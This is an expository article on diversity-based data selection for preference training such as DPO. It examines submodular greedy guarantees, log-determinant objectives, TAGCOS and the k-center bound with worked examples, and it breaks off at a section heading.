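# What diversity-based data selection guarantees promise for preference training

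## Preference training and the selection of its data

Preference training is a late stage in developing a language model. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate good answers to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, the model learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. Developers use it to make assistants more helpful and truthful, and less willing to assist with harm.

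Collections of preference comparisons have grown large. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 61,135 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a popular public set, and 259,922 in Dolci-Instruct-DPO, which belongs to the open Olmo 3 family of models. Much of this data is probably redundant, and researchers have proposed several ways to pick a small, varied subset to train on. Some of these methods come with mathematical guarantees about quantities such as coverage, volume and gradient error, but developers care about how the trained model behaves. Connecting the guarantees to the model's behavior requires an argument that starts from how preference training works.

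### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺, and a rejected response y⁻. The preference label may come from a person, another language model acting as judge, or a rule of thumb such as preferring the larger model's answer.

The usual way to learn from such pairs assumes that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams, turns two rewards into a probability:

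P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose each of two responses with equal rewards 50 percent of the time. If the rewards differ by 1, they choose the higher-reward response 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 percent. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The model also restricts which preferences are possible. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. For example, if people choose A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C equally often, they must choose A over C 88 percent of the time. A figure of 80 percent would violate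 the model, even though the order A, B, C would still be consistent.

A reward model is a network that estimates r, typically a language model with a single number as its output. Developers fit it by minimising

L(reward model) = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over the preference pairs. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference model π₀, normally the model as it stood before this stage.

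Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the policy π that solves the penalised problem exactly (a policy is just the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses). For that policy, the reward equals β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and the extra term cancels. What remains goes straight into the loss above:

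L(DPO) = − average of log σ(m)

m = β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) )

The quantity m is the margin. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the natural logarithm of the preferred response's probability by 4 and lowered that of the rejected response by 6. The margin is then 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.0, the model's implied probability for the correct label is σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss on this pair is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. Before training, the policy and reference were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was ln 2 = 0.693. A margin of −1 would give a loss of 1.313. A drop of 2 for the preferred response and 12 for the rejected one also yields a margin of 1.0, because the margin depends only on the difference between the two changes.

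Rafailov and colleagues also derived the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. Each pair pushes the likelihood of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, with a weight proportional to 1 − σ(m). In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when the margin reaches 1. Pairs that the model already orders correctly lose influence as training continues, which complicates selecting data by gradient because the result depends on when in training the gradients are measured.

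### Pools, embeddings and difference vectors

A selection method chooses its subset from a pool, the full set of candidate examples. To compare examples, the method represents each one as a point in a space using an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with related content tend to have embeddings that are close together. The similarity of two examples is then a function of the distance or angle between their embeddings. A common choice is exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance and s sets the scale. It equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart.

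A selection objective, built from the points or their similarities, scores whole subsets. Facility location, for example, sums each pool point's similarity to its nearest selected point. The points, their similarities and the objective all depend on the network that produces the embedding, and the survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) stresses how heavily geometric methods depend on its quality.

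With preference pairs there is a further choice to make, because a pair contains three texts. One can embed the prompt alone, or the prompt together with one response. Or one can take the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, which gives the difference vector:

z = h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)

Here h(x, y) is the feature vector of response y to prompt x. In *DOG-DPO*, a selection method for safety data, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) obtain h by averaging a frozen language model's last-layer activations over the response. They argue that the DPO margin is roughly w·z, where w is a direction that neighbouring pairs approximately share. If the reward is linear in the features, r = w·h, the relation is exact, and preference learning becomes ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors. With two features, h(x, y⁺) = (3, 5) and h(x, y⁻) = (1, 4) give z = (2, 1).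 For w = (0.4, 0.2), the margin is again 1.0 and the loss again 0.313.

### Three tasks that share the mathematics

People select data for different reasons, and the papers do not always keep them apart.

One task is pruning, in which the developer discards part of a pool that is already labelled. Zhang and colleagues used a diversity criterion to cut a pool of 259,000 labelled safety pairs to 30,000, or 11.6 percent. Pruning can also use criteria other than diversity. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) dropped the pairs that were hardest for the model, keeping the easier half of UltraFeedback, and improved win rates on the automated benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 percent over plain DPO. Pruning is judged by the final model, which may be better than one trained on the whole pool.

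A second task is to decide which pairs to label. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, observe that responses are cheap to generate but human judgements are expensive. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 possible pairs, of which only a few would go to annotators. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of selection active learning, at least when labelling proceeds in rounds.

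The third is to approximate the full training run with fewer gradient computations. The subset succeeds if training on it produces nearly the same model as training on the whole pool.

All three use the same tools. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) motivates them with both trimming training sets and choosing what to annotate. D-optimal design, a criterion from classical statistics, sums the products zzᵀ into an information matrix and picks examples to maximise its determinant. The mathematics carries over to preference pairs, where z is the difference vector between two responses, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses turns z into −z and leaves zzᵀ unchanged. A designer can therefore compute the matrix before anyone labels the pairs. But a similarity between difference vectors generally changes when one label flips, so computing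 it requires the labels.

The guarantees themselves have distinct origins:

- The classic bound for submodular functions, set functions whose gain from adding an item never grows as the set grows, is task-neutral. It concerns how well a simple greedy procedure maximises the function, whatever the function is for.
- The k-center bound, which works with the largest distance from any pool point to its nearest selected point, comes from labelling. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to know which images to send to annotators.
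- Gradient coresets, small weighted subsets whose combined gradient stays near that of the pool, aim at cheaper training. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, promise a speed-up equal to the pool's size divided by the subset's, so a tenth of the data means a tenth of the gradient computations per pass.
- Optimal design is for choosing measurements before making them. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) applies D-optimality to feature differences under the Bradley–Terry model, and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) and *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) extend the approach to lists and larger groups of items. By the account in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), D-optimal design is now an especially popular basis for active preference learning.
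- A determinantal point process is a random choice of subset that favours dissimilar items. Its mathematics describes the draw, and presupposes neither labels nor a training run.

DOG-DPO uses a determinant criterion to prune labelled preference pairs. Most uses of this kind came later and borrowed the criterion from earlier work. Han and colleagues point to an exception, a 2025 paper by Kveton and co-authors on active learning for DPO that also covers selecting from already labelled pairs.

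### Four meanings of diversity

A "diverse" set of preference data can be diverse in its prompts, responses, difference vectors or labellers, and these can vary separately.

With a fixed annotation budget, collecting more responses per prompt means using fewer prompts. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, held the number of annotations fixed and compared many prompts with two responses each against half as many prompts with four each. For a small model, OPT-1.3B, the average reward score was 53.8 with 24,000 prompts and two responses each, and 55.3 with 12,000 prompts and four each. The ordering was the same for LLaMA-7B. The result favours varied responses, but a reward model rather than people ranked them, and the additional responses came from two other language models, so the longer rankings also introduced new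 sources.

Extra responses help little if they are all similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that language models produce similar answers by default, which limits what annotators' choices can reveal. The paper therefore samples the candidate responses for its Community Alignment dataset to differ from one another.

The number of people who label preference data varies widely. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic project, got about 80 percent of its comparisons from roughly 20 crowdworkers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI, who agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) drew on 1,500 participants, and Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that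 were each annotated by at least ten people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats how many people it takes to represent a population as an open question. Text embeddings do not record who labelled the text. If two people from different countries label the same pair the same way, their entries are exact duplicates in the embedding space, and a diversity objective gives no reason to keep both.

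Difference vectors are the least intuitive of the four, and an experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can vary much less than the prompts do. The researchers built preference pairs across a set of prompts in which the preferred response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. Suppose, as a simplification, that a response's features are the sum of a topic part, set by the prompt, and a style part. The topic part then cancels in the subtraction, and every pair has the same z, which represents one extra heading. A coverage score over prompt embeddings could rate such a set highly, even though its difference vectors would span a single direction. After training on these pairs, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from an average of 5.9 bold sections per response to 81.1.

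Production data can have a similar structure. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs take every preferred response from one large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected response from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Any habit in which the two models differ therefore helps predict the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) derives how accurately a classifier can pick the preferred response from one stylistic feature alone. If the feature appears in a share p of the first model's responses and a share q of the second's, the accuracy is ½ + ½|p − q|. For example, if one model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its responses and the other in 30 percent, the accuracy is 75 percent. Sampling more prompts from the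 same mix does not reduce it.

### The chain of claims

The case for selecting preference data by diversity runs through four claims, each of which is supposed to follow from the one before.

1. The subset scores well on its selection objective. Its coverage or volume comes close to the best that any subset of the same size could reach.
2. It therefore approximates the pool. The average loss on the subset, or the gradient of that loss, with weights where the method uses them, is close to the same quantity on all the data.
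3. The model trained on the subset is therefore close to the full-data model, either in its parameters or in the loss it achieves.
4. It therefore behaves as wanted. It answers truthfully, say, or declines harmful requests, including on prompts that nobody put in the pool.

With the dataset sizes from DOG-DPO, the first claim would be about the determinant score of 30,000 pairs. The second would be about how well the DPO loss or gradient on those pairs matches that on all 259,000. The third would compare two trained models, and the fourth would be about what such a model does when a user tries to talk it into something dangerous.

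Individual papers cover different parts of this argument. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues go from the first claim to the third. Their facility location score controls an upper bound on the gradient error, and for a class of well-behaved losses, the gradient error limits how far the final parameters can be from the full-data optimum. Sener and Savarese relate the covering radius to the average loss over the pool. Han and colleagues skip the full-data model and directly relate the choice of which pairs to label to the final policy's reward, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

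## Submodular maximisation and the 63 percent guarantee

The first claim is that the selected subset scores nearly as well as any other of its size. Trying every subset to find the best one is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 pairs from 100. Most methods instead use a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that raises the score most. For one class of selection objectives, this provably reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible score.

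### The two conditions

Let f(S) be the score of a subset S. The gain from adding an item v to S is f(S with v) − f(S). The theorem needs two properties:

- The function f is submodular if the gain from v never grows as other items join the set.
- It is monotone if no gain is ever negative.

Submodular functions allow for substitutes but not complements, a distinction Bilmes explains with groceries. Coffee and tea are substitutes, because someone who already has one will pay less for the other. Tea and lemon are complements, because lemon is worth more to someone who has tea.

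Facility location sums each pool point's similarity to its nearest selected point, and it meets both conditions if no similarity is negative. If a pool point's best match in the selected set has similarity 0.6, adding an item with similarity 0.9 to that point raises its contribution to the score by 0.3. If the set already holds an item with similarity 0.9, the new one adds nothing for that point. A point's best match never gets worse as the set grows, so the gain from adding a given item never increases.

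### Why greedy selection reaches 63 percent

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved the bound in 1978. Let OPT be the score of the best set of k items, and let the gap be OPT minus the current greedy score. The empty set scores zero, so the gap starts at OPT.

1. Imagine adding all k items of the best set to the current greedy set, one after another. By monotonicity, the enlarged set scores at least OPT, so the k gains add up to at least the gap.
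2. By submodularity, each of those items would gain at least as much if it joined the greedy set first. These k direct gains therefore also add up to at least the gap, and one of them must be at least 1/k of it.
3. The greedy algorithm takes the largest gain on offer, so each step closes at least 1/k of the gap.
4. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT remains.

For k = 2 the remainder is at most 25 percent, and for k = 10 it is at most 34.9 percent. As k grows, this bound approaches 1/e, or 36.8 percent, so the greedy set always scores at least 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 percent, of what the best k items could score. The same argument shows that a greedy set of 5k items reaches at least 99 percent of that best score.

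More computation barely improves the guarantee. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied algorithms that try every possible group of q starting items and continue greedily from each. They proved that no algorithm with a comparable number of computations has a better guarantee. With k = 100, trying every starting pair raises the guarantee from 63.4 to 64.1 percent, while the number of computations grows from the order of n to the order of n³, where n is the size of the pool. The guarantee is limited because an algorithm can get information about f only by scoring sets, and for some functions nearly every score it gets gives no clue to which set is best. Some functions are hard to maximise even when their full description is available. If the task is to pick k sets with the largest possible union, no efficient algorithm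 can guarantee more than 63.2 percent of the maximum unless P = NP.

These are worst cases, and greedy selection usually does much better. But the theorem itself provides only the floor.

### Four preference pairs

For example, a pool might contain four preference pairs, a, b, c and d, with a budget of two. The similarity is 0.9 between a and b, 0.9 between c and d, and 0.1 between any other two. Each pair has similarity 1 to itself.

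The greedy algorithm can start with any pair, because each pair alone scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.1. If it starts with a, adding b would gain only 0.1, while adding c would gain 0.9 for c itself and 0.8 for d. The algorithm therefore takes c and finishes with 3.8, the best possible score.

The general floor is 63.2 percent of 3.8, or about 2.40. If two pairs are chosen at random instead, four of the six possible subsets take one pair from each cluster and score 3.8. The other two, {a, b} and {c, d}, score 2.2. The average is 3.27, which is well above the general floor and also above the sharper floor of 2.85 that holds for k = 2. Random selection picks two near-duplicates one time in three, which the greedy algorithm avoids here, but in a large pool this bad luck largely averages out.

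*SubZeroCore* (Moser, Nauen and colleagues, 2025) allows the same comparison at a realistic scale. It scores a subset by the share of pool points that are selected or have a selected point among their K nearest neighbours, and derives the expected share for a random subset. If the subset is a tenth of a large pool and K is 9, the expected share is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The score is monotone and submodular, so the theorem applies, but because no subset can score above 100 percent, the score it guarantees for greedy selection is at most 63 percent. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that greedy selection beats a random draw.

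Suppose we reverse the label of b, so that it favours the response it used to reject. If the similarities come from prompts alone, every score stays the same, and {a, c} and {b, c} still tie at 3.8. But suppose a and b are two wordings of one question, each with a flattering answer and a candid one. Training on {a, c} then pushes the model towards candour, and training on {b, c} towards flattery. The whole pool contains one label favouring each kind of answer, so a model trained on all of it would learn little about which to prefer. A cosine similarity between difference vectors would change from 0.9 to −0.9 after the reversal, but the developer would then have to clip or shift the negative values before the theorem applied.

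### The log-determinant

A second popular objective measures diversity as volume. Each item has a feature vector, and the matrix L holds the inner products between these vectors. For a subset S, the determinant of the corresponding submatrix of L is the squared volume of the box that the selected vectors span. The vectors of two near-duplicates point in almost the same direction, so their box is almost flat. The logarithm of this determinant is submodular, and researchers often maximise it greedily.

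However, the log-determinant is often not monotone. If every vector has length 1, the diagonal of L consists of ones. Each new vector multiplies the squared volume by its squared distance from the span of those already chosen, which is at most 1, so the logarithm never rises. In the four-pair example, a single pair scores log 1 = 0, {a, c} scores log 0.99 = −0.01, and {a, b} scores log 0.19 = −1.66. A floor of 63 percent cannot be met here, because 63 percent of −0.01 is −0.006, which is higher than any two pairs can score.

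Hemmi, Oki and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process*, state that monotonicity holds if the smallest eigenvalue of L is at least 1, but that this is not always true in practice. If L has ones on the diagonal, its eigenvalues average 1, so the condition can hold only if they all equal 1, meaning that no two items have any similarity. Their version of the greedy algorithm stops once no item has a positive gain, so on a matrix with a unit diagonal it would stop before choosing anything. Other work assumes the eigenvalue condition, and *Scalable Learning and MAP Inference for Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2020) notes that there is no particular evidence for it in practical models.

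Papers on language-model data sometimes omit the monotonicity condition. In *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) use a similarity matrix with a unit diagonal, optionally multiplied by quality scores. They cite the 1978 theorem for the greedy algorithm and mention submodularity but not monotonicity. High enough quality scores can restore monotonicity, but without them the algorithm is a heuristic, though it may still be a good one.

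Rescaling L can make the theorem apply, as long as L has full rank. Multiplying L by a constant c adds k log c to the score of every set of size k, so the ranking of those sets does not change, and a large enough c makes the function monotone. In the four-pair example the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, so c = 10 is enough. The greedy algorithm would pick the same pairs as before, but now with a guarantee. This is a reason to be suspicious of percentages of a logarithm, since they depend on the units.

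A more common repair is to use log det(I + L), where I is the identity matrix. Adding an item then multiplies the determinant by at least 1, so the function is always monotone. For the four pairs, the scores are:

| Objective | One pair from each cluster | Two near-duplicates | 63 percent of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 3.80 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| log det L | −0.01 | −1.66 | does not apply |
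| log det(I + L) | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.87 |

With facility location, the near-duplicates score below the floor. With log det(I + L), they score well above it, and the problem persists in larger sets. Suppose a pool contains many copies of each of 1,000 unrelated examples, all with vectors of length 1. The best 1,000-item subset has one copy of each and scores 1,000 × log 2 = 693, so the floor is 438. A subset with three copies each of 333 examples, plus one other example, scores 333 × log 4 + log 2 = 462. The greedy algorithm would never choose this subset, but it satisfies the guarantee even though two-thirds of its items are duplicates.

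The gap looks larger still without the logarithm, because multiplying the log-determinant by 0.63 raises the determinant to the power 0.63. In this example, the best determinant is about 10³⁰¹ and the guaranteed minimum is about 10¹⁹⁰.

Direct guarantees for the determinant of L are weak too. Greedy selection comes within a factor of (k!)², or about 13 trillion for k = 10, of the best determinant, according to *Composable Coresets for Determinant Maximization* (Gollapudi, Mahabadi and Sivashankar, 2023). The best known algorithm achieves a factor of eᵏ, or about 22,000 for k = 10, and some exponential dependence on k is unavoidable unless P = NP. *Exponential Inapproximability of Selecting a Maximum Volume Sub-matrix* (2010) describes a contrived case in which greedy selection gets only 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of the best volume. Gollapudi and colleagues proved that, after greedy selection, swapping one selected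 vector for an unselected one can increase the volume by a factor of at most 1 + √k, or about 18 for k = 300, but in their experiments on real data the factor stayed below 1.5. This is good evidence for the algorithm, though it rules out only single swaps, and a very different subset might still have a much larger volume.

A method can also start from an objective that meets the conditions and then optimise something else. *NADS* (Zhang, Wu and Du, 2026) selects synthetic examples that help a model keep its old abilities during fine-tuning. Its objective adds a usefulness score to log det(I + L). Because greedy selection is slow on large pools, NADS keeps only the diagonal entries of a related matrix and optimises that approximation by gradient steps, a procedure the 63 percent bound does not cover. The approximation can miss duplication. It gives two copies of the vector (1, 1) the same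 score as the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), although the exact determinants are 5 and 9.

### Weak submodularity and TAGCOS

Some objectives are only approximately submodular. A monotone function is γ-weakly submodular if the separate gains of any group of items add up to at least γ times their joint gain. Submodular functions have γ = 1. In step 2 of the proof, the direct gains now total at least γ times the gap, so the greedy guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), or 39 percent for γ = 0.5.

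Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *TAGCOS*, apply this idea to instruction data, which pairs requests with model answers. They compute a gradient for each of 1,068,549 examples, sort the gradients into 100 clusters, and select 5 percent of the examples, about 53,427. Within each cluster, an algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly adds the example that best matches the remaining error, then readjusts the weights. The aim is for the weighted gradient of the selected examples to match the cluster's average. Their constant is

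γ = λ / (λ + M G²)

where M is the number of selected examples, G is the largest gradient norm, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With λ = G = 1 and no clusters, γ is 1/53,428, and the greedy floor is about 0.002 percent of the best score. With 100 equal clusters, M falls to about 534 in each and the floor rises to 0.19 percent. A larger λ would raise γ, but it would also shrink the weights and spoil the match that the method is trying to achieve.

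*TAGCOS* has its own guarantee, which is that the algorithm reaches a given precision with at most 1/γ times as many examples as the optimal subset, times a logarithmic factor. In an average cluster, which has about 10,685 examples, 1/γ is 535. If the optimal subset has 20 examples, the limit is already 10,700 before the logarithmic factor, so the theorem doesn't rule out needing the whole cluster. The constant is a worst case, and real gradients may behave far better.

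The experiments are more encouraging. Llama-2-7B averaged 48.35 on three benchmarks after training on the TAGCOS subset, compared with 46.79 for the random baseline and 49.58 for the full pool. Mistral-7B, trained on the same selected examples, scored 60.38, compared with 58.47 for the random baseline. But the advantage over random selection depends on the settings. The Llama average fell slightly below random, to 46.48, with 20 clusters instead of 100, and to 46.61 when the gradients came from checkpoints across the whole warm-up run rather than from before convergence. The formula for γ implies that more, smaller clusters should help, but 200 clusters did worse than 100, at 47.44. The method may well be useful, but we can't tell from the theorem when it will be.

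### When the objective is the training likelihood

All these objectives are proxies. The best argument for submodular selection is that, for two simple classifiers, the score measures how well the trained model fits the pool. *Submodularity in Data Subset Selection and Active Learning* (Wei, Iyer and Bilmes, 2015) established this connection, and *Submodular Optimization and Data Processing* (Wei, 2016) gives the full derivation.

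A naive Bayes classifier learns by counting how often each feature value occurs with each label. If it is trained on a subset S, the log-likelihood it assigns to the entire labelled pool splits into three terms. The first multiplies the pool's count for each combination of feature value and label by the logarithm of the subset's count, then sums the results. Because a logarithm grows more slowly as the count rises, the tenth example of a combination adds less than the first, so this term is submodular. The second term depends only on how many examples of each label S contains, and the third only on the size of S. Both are constant if S has a fixed size and the same label proportions as the pool. Maximising the submodular term then also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the full-data model and the subset model.

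For this classifier, then, the first claim in the chain leads to the third without any assumption about embeddings. The result applies to log-likelihood on the training pool, not accuracy on new data. If the size and label proportions are not fixed, the objective is a difference of submodular functions, and Wei notes that practical algorithms for this problem have no worst-case guarantee. Fixing the label proportions also lowers the greedy algorithm's guarantee from 63 to 50 percent.

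The second case explains facility location. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new item the label of the closest training example. Wei assumes that a point's likelihood falls off exponentially with its squared distance to the nearest selected example of the same label. Under the same restrictions on S, the log-likelihood is a constant plus one facility location score per label. Maximising coverage is therefore right, at least for a model that works by proximity.

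A neural network doesn't obviously work that way, and Wei's experiments suggest that the mismatch matters. On handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour objective clearly beat random selection for a nearest-neighbour classifier. For a small convolutional network, it beat random selection only with the smallest subsets and matched it with larger ones. Wei concluded that the objective did not fit the network. Results improved a great deal when the method first narrowed the pool to images the current network classified with low confidence, then selected from those for coverage.

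### Is alignment quality submodular?

One could try to extend Wei's argument by letting f(S) be the quality of the behaviour a model learns from the preference pairs in S. The 63 percent bound would then apply only if adding a pair never made the behaviour worse and never made another pair more useful.

The first condition, that adding pairs never lowers quality, fails in practice. Gao and colleagues got a better model by discarding the harder half of UltraFeedback, so adding those pairs back would lower quality. Adding mislabelled pairs, such as the reversed pair b, can also lower it.

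The second fails when a lesson depends on contrast. Take two preference pairs. In p, someone asks how to kill a frozen computer process, and the preferred response answers while the rejected one refuses. In q, someone asks how to kill a neighbour, and the preferred response refuses. Describe each response by two features, whether it answers and whether it answers a dangerous request. The difference vectors are (1, 0) for p and (−1, −1) for q. Now train a linear reward from scratch:

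| Training pairs | Harmless request | Dangerous request | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Coin toss | Coin toss | 1 of 2 on average |
| p | Answers | Answers | 1 of 2 |
| q | Refuses | Refuses | 1 of 2 |
| p and q | Answers | Refuses | 2 of 2 |

With p alone, the reward weights point along (1, 0), which favours answering everything. With q alone, they point along (−1, −1), which favours refusing everything. With both, they point along (1, −2), which rewards answering the harmless request and penalises answering the dangerous one. Neither pair improves quality by itself, but adding the second to the first raises it by a full point, as in Bilmes's tea and lemon example. Weak submodularity doesn't restore the bound, because the separate gains sum to zero, which makes γ zero. A greedy algorithm that could measure true quality would have no reason to start with either pair, and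 would first choose any third pair that had a tiny benefit of its own.

Real language models don't start from scratch, so one that already distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones might learn the right rule from q alone. A model also surely learns less from the hundredth refusal of the same request than from the first. Adding pairs probably brings diminishing returns in alignment quality when the pairs are similar, and increasing returns when the model needs examples on both sides of a boundary to learn where it lies.

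Coverage scores based on prompts handle those boundaries badly. Two requests that differ in one crucial word can have very similar embeddings, so facility location may treat p and q as near-duplicates and keep only one. Difference vectors distinguish p from q better, since the two vectors point in largely opposite directions. The vectors for a and the reversed b in the four-pair pool do too. If b's label is a mistake, a developer should drop b, but if b is the dangerous version of a's request, the model needs both.

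## Covering every point: the k-center bound

Facility location measures average coverage, so a subset can score well even if it contains nothing similar to a few pool points. The k-center objective is stricter because it depends only on the covering radius, the largest distance from any pool point to its nearest selected point. The best subset has the smallest radius. Sener and Savarese proved that, under certain assumptions, this radius limits the difference between a model's average loss on the whole pool and its average loss on the examples it trained on. If the loss on those examples is zero, a small radius means a small loss on the pool, which is a version of the third claim in the chain.

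### The theorem

The setting is image classification. A pool holds n points, each with one of C possible labels. A developer labels a subset S and trains a model on it. With probability at least 1 − γ,

| average loss on the pool − average loss on S | ≤ δ (λ_loss + λ_label L C) + √( L² ln(1/γ) / 2n )

- δ is the covering radius of S.
- λ_loss is the fastest rate at which the model's loss can change with distance, for a fixed label.
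- λ_label is the fastest rate at which the probability of any label can change with distance.
- L is the largest possible loss, and C is the number of labels.
- γ is the accepted risk that the bound fails because of chance in the labels.

Suppose the loss is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so L = 1. With two labels, λ_loss = 0.5, λ_label = 0.25 and a radius of 0.2, the first term is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.2. For a pool of 60,000 points and γ = 0.05, the second term is 0.005. At a radius of 1, the bound would be 1.005, which is useless because the difference can never exceed 1.

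The number of selected points doesn't appear in the formula. Sener and Savarese conclude that another label doesn't help unless it shrinks the radius.

The proof compares each pool point with its nearest selected point, which is at most δ away.

1. Pretend that the pool point has the label probabilities of its selected neighbour. Each of the C probabilities is off by at most λ_label δ, and a wrong label costs at most L, so the error is at most λ_label L C δ.
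2. Pretend that the model's loss for each label is also the same as at the neighbour. This adds an error of at most λ_loss δ.
3. What remains is the model's expected loss at the neighbour, which the theorem takes to be zero.
4. The first three steps limit the expected loss, but the actual labels are random draws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, supplies the square-root term.

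### Farthest-first selection

Finding the subset with the smallest radius is NP-hard, even for points in a plane. The usual shortcut is farthest-first selection, which starts from any point and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything selected so far. Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1985 that the resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible radius, OPT, for the same number of points. Wilson (2026), in *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers*, gives a short proof:

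1. Let r be the final radius, and let x be a pool point at distance r from the selection. The algorithm always took the farthest point and never took x, so every point it added was at least r from the earlier ones.
2. The k selected points and x are therefore k + 1 points that all lie at least r apart.
3. The best selection has only k centers, and every point is within OPT of one of them. Two of the k + 1 points must share a center, so they are at most 2 × OPT apart.
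4. Hence r is at most 2 × OPT.

The factor of 2 can't be improved for this algorithm. If the pool is the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the budget is one, the best choice is the point 1, which gives a radius of 1, but the algorithm gets a radius of 2 if it starts at 0. According to *Reverse Greedy is Bad for k-Center* (Hershkowitz and Kehne, 2018), no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than a factor of 2.

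The third step uses the triangle inequality. One minus the cosine similarity, a common way to compare embeddings, does not obey it. *Whispering Wisely* (2026), which selects speech recordings this way, therefore doesn't claim the guarantee. But Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, notes that √(2(1 − cosine)) is a true distance and that farthest-first selection makes the same choices with either measure. The factor of 2 holds for that distance, which implies a factor of 4 for one minus the cosine.

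A developer can measure the radius after making a selection, so the factor matters less than how small the radius can get. When data has many dimensions, the radius shrinks slowly as more points are selected. When Wilson increased the selection from 1,000 to 5,000 points, the radius fell by 30 percent in an 18-dimensional pool, but by only 14 percent in a 100-dimensional pool of digit images.

### The assumption of zero loss

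The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, that the loss and the label probabilities change smoothly, and that the model has zero loss at every selected point. Sener and Savarese acknowledge that the last assumption is not entirely realistic. They proved smoothness for one loss, the Euclidean distance between predicted and desired probabilities, but trained their networks with cross-entropy, which the proof doesn't cover.

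The smoothness constant can also be very large. It includes a factor α for every layer of the network, where α is the largest total weight going into any neuron. For a 16-layer network like the one in the paper, with ten classes and α = 2, the constant is about 20,000. The paper notes that one can shrink α without changing which label the network favours, but smaller weights also make the network less confident, so its loss at the selected points is not zero.

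Equilbey also found a problem in the third step of the proof. The step requires zero conditional risk, meaning that the loss at each selected point must be zero for every label that could have occurred there, not just for the labels annotators gave. The two conditions are equivalent if each point has only one possible label, but otherwise zero conditional risk is much stronger.

Equilbey's counterexample uses coin-flip labels, and it translates directly to preferences. Suppose that in each of 60,000 pairs, people are equally likely to prefer either response. A developer gets one pair labelled and trains a model that can only learn "always choose the first" or "always choose the second". The model fits its one label perfectly. Both smoothness constants are zero, because neither the loss nor the label probabilities differ between pairs, so the bound is 0.005 at any radius. Yet the model is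 wrong on about half the pool, so the true difference is about 0.5. Assuming zero conditional risk excludes this case, because the other label had a 50 percent chance at the labelled pair and would have given a loss of 1. Sener and Savarese's proof works under this stronger assumption, but their theorem is false as worded.

### How small the radius must be

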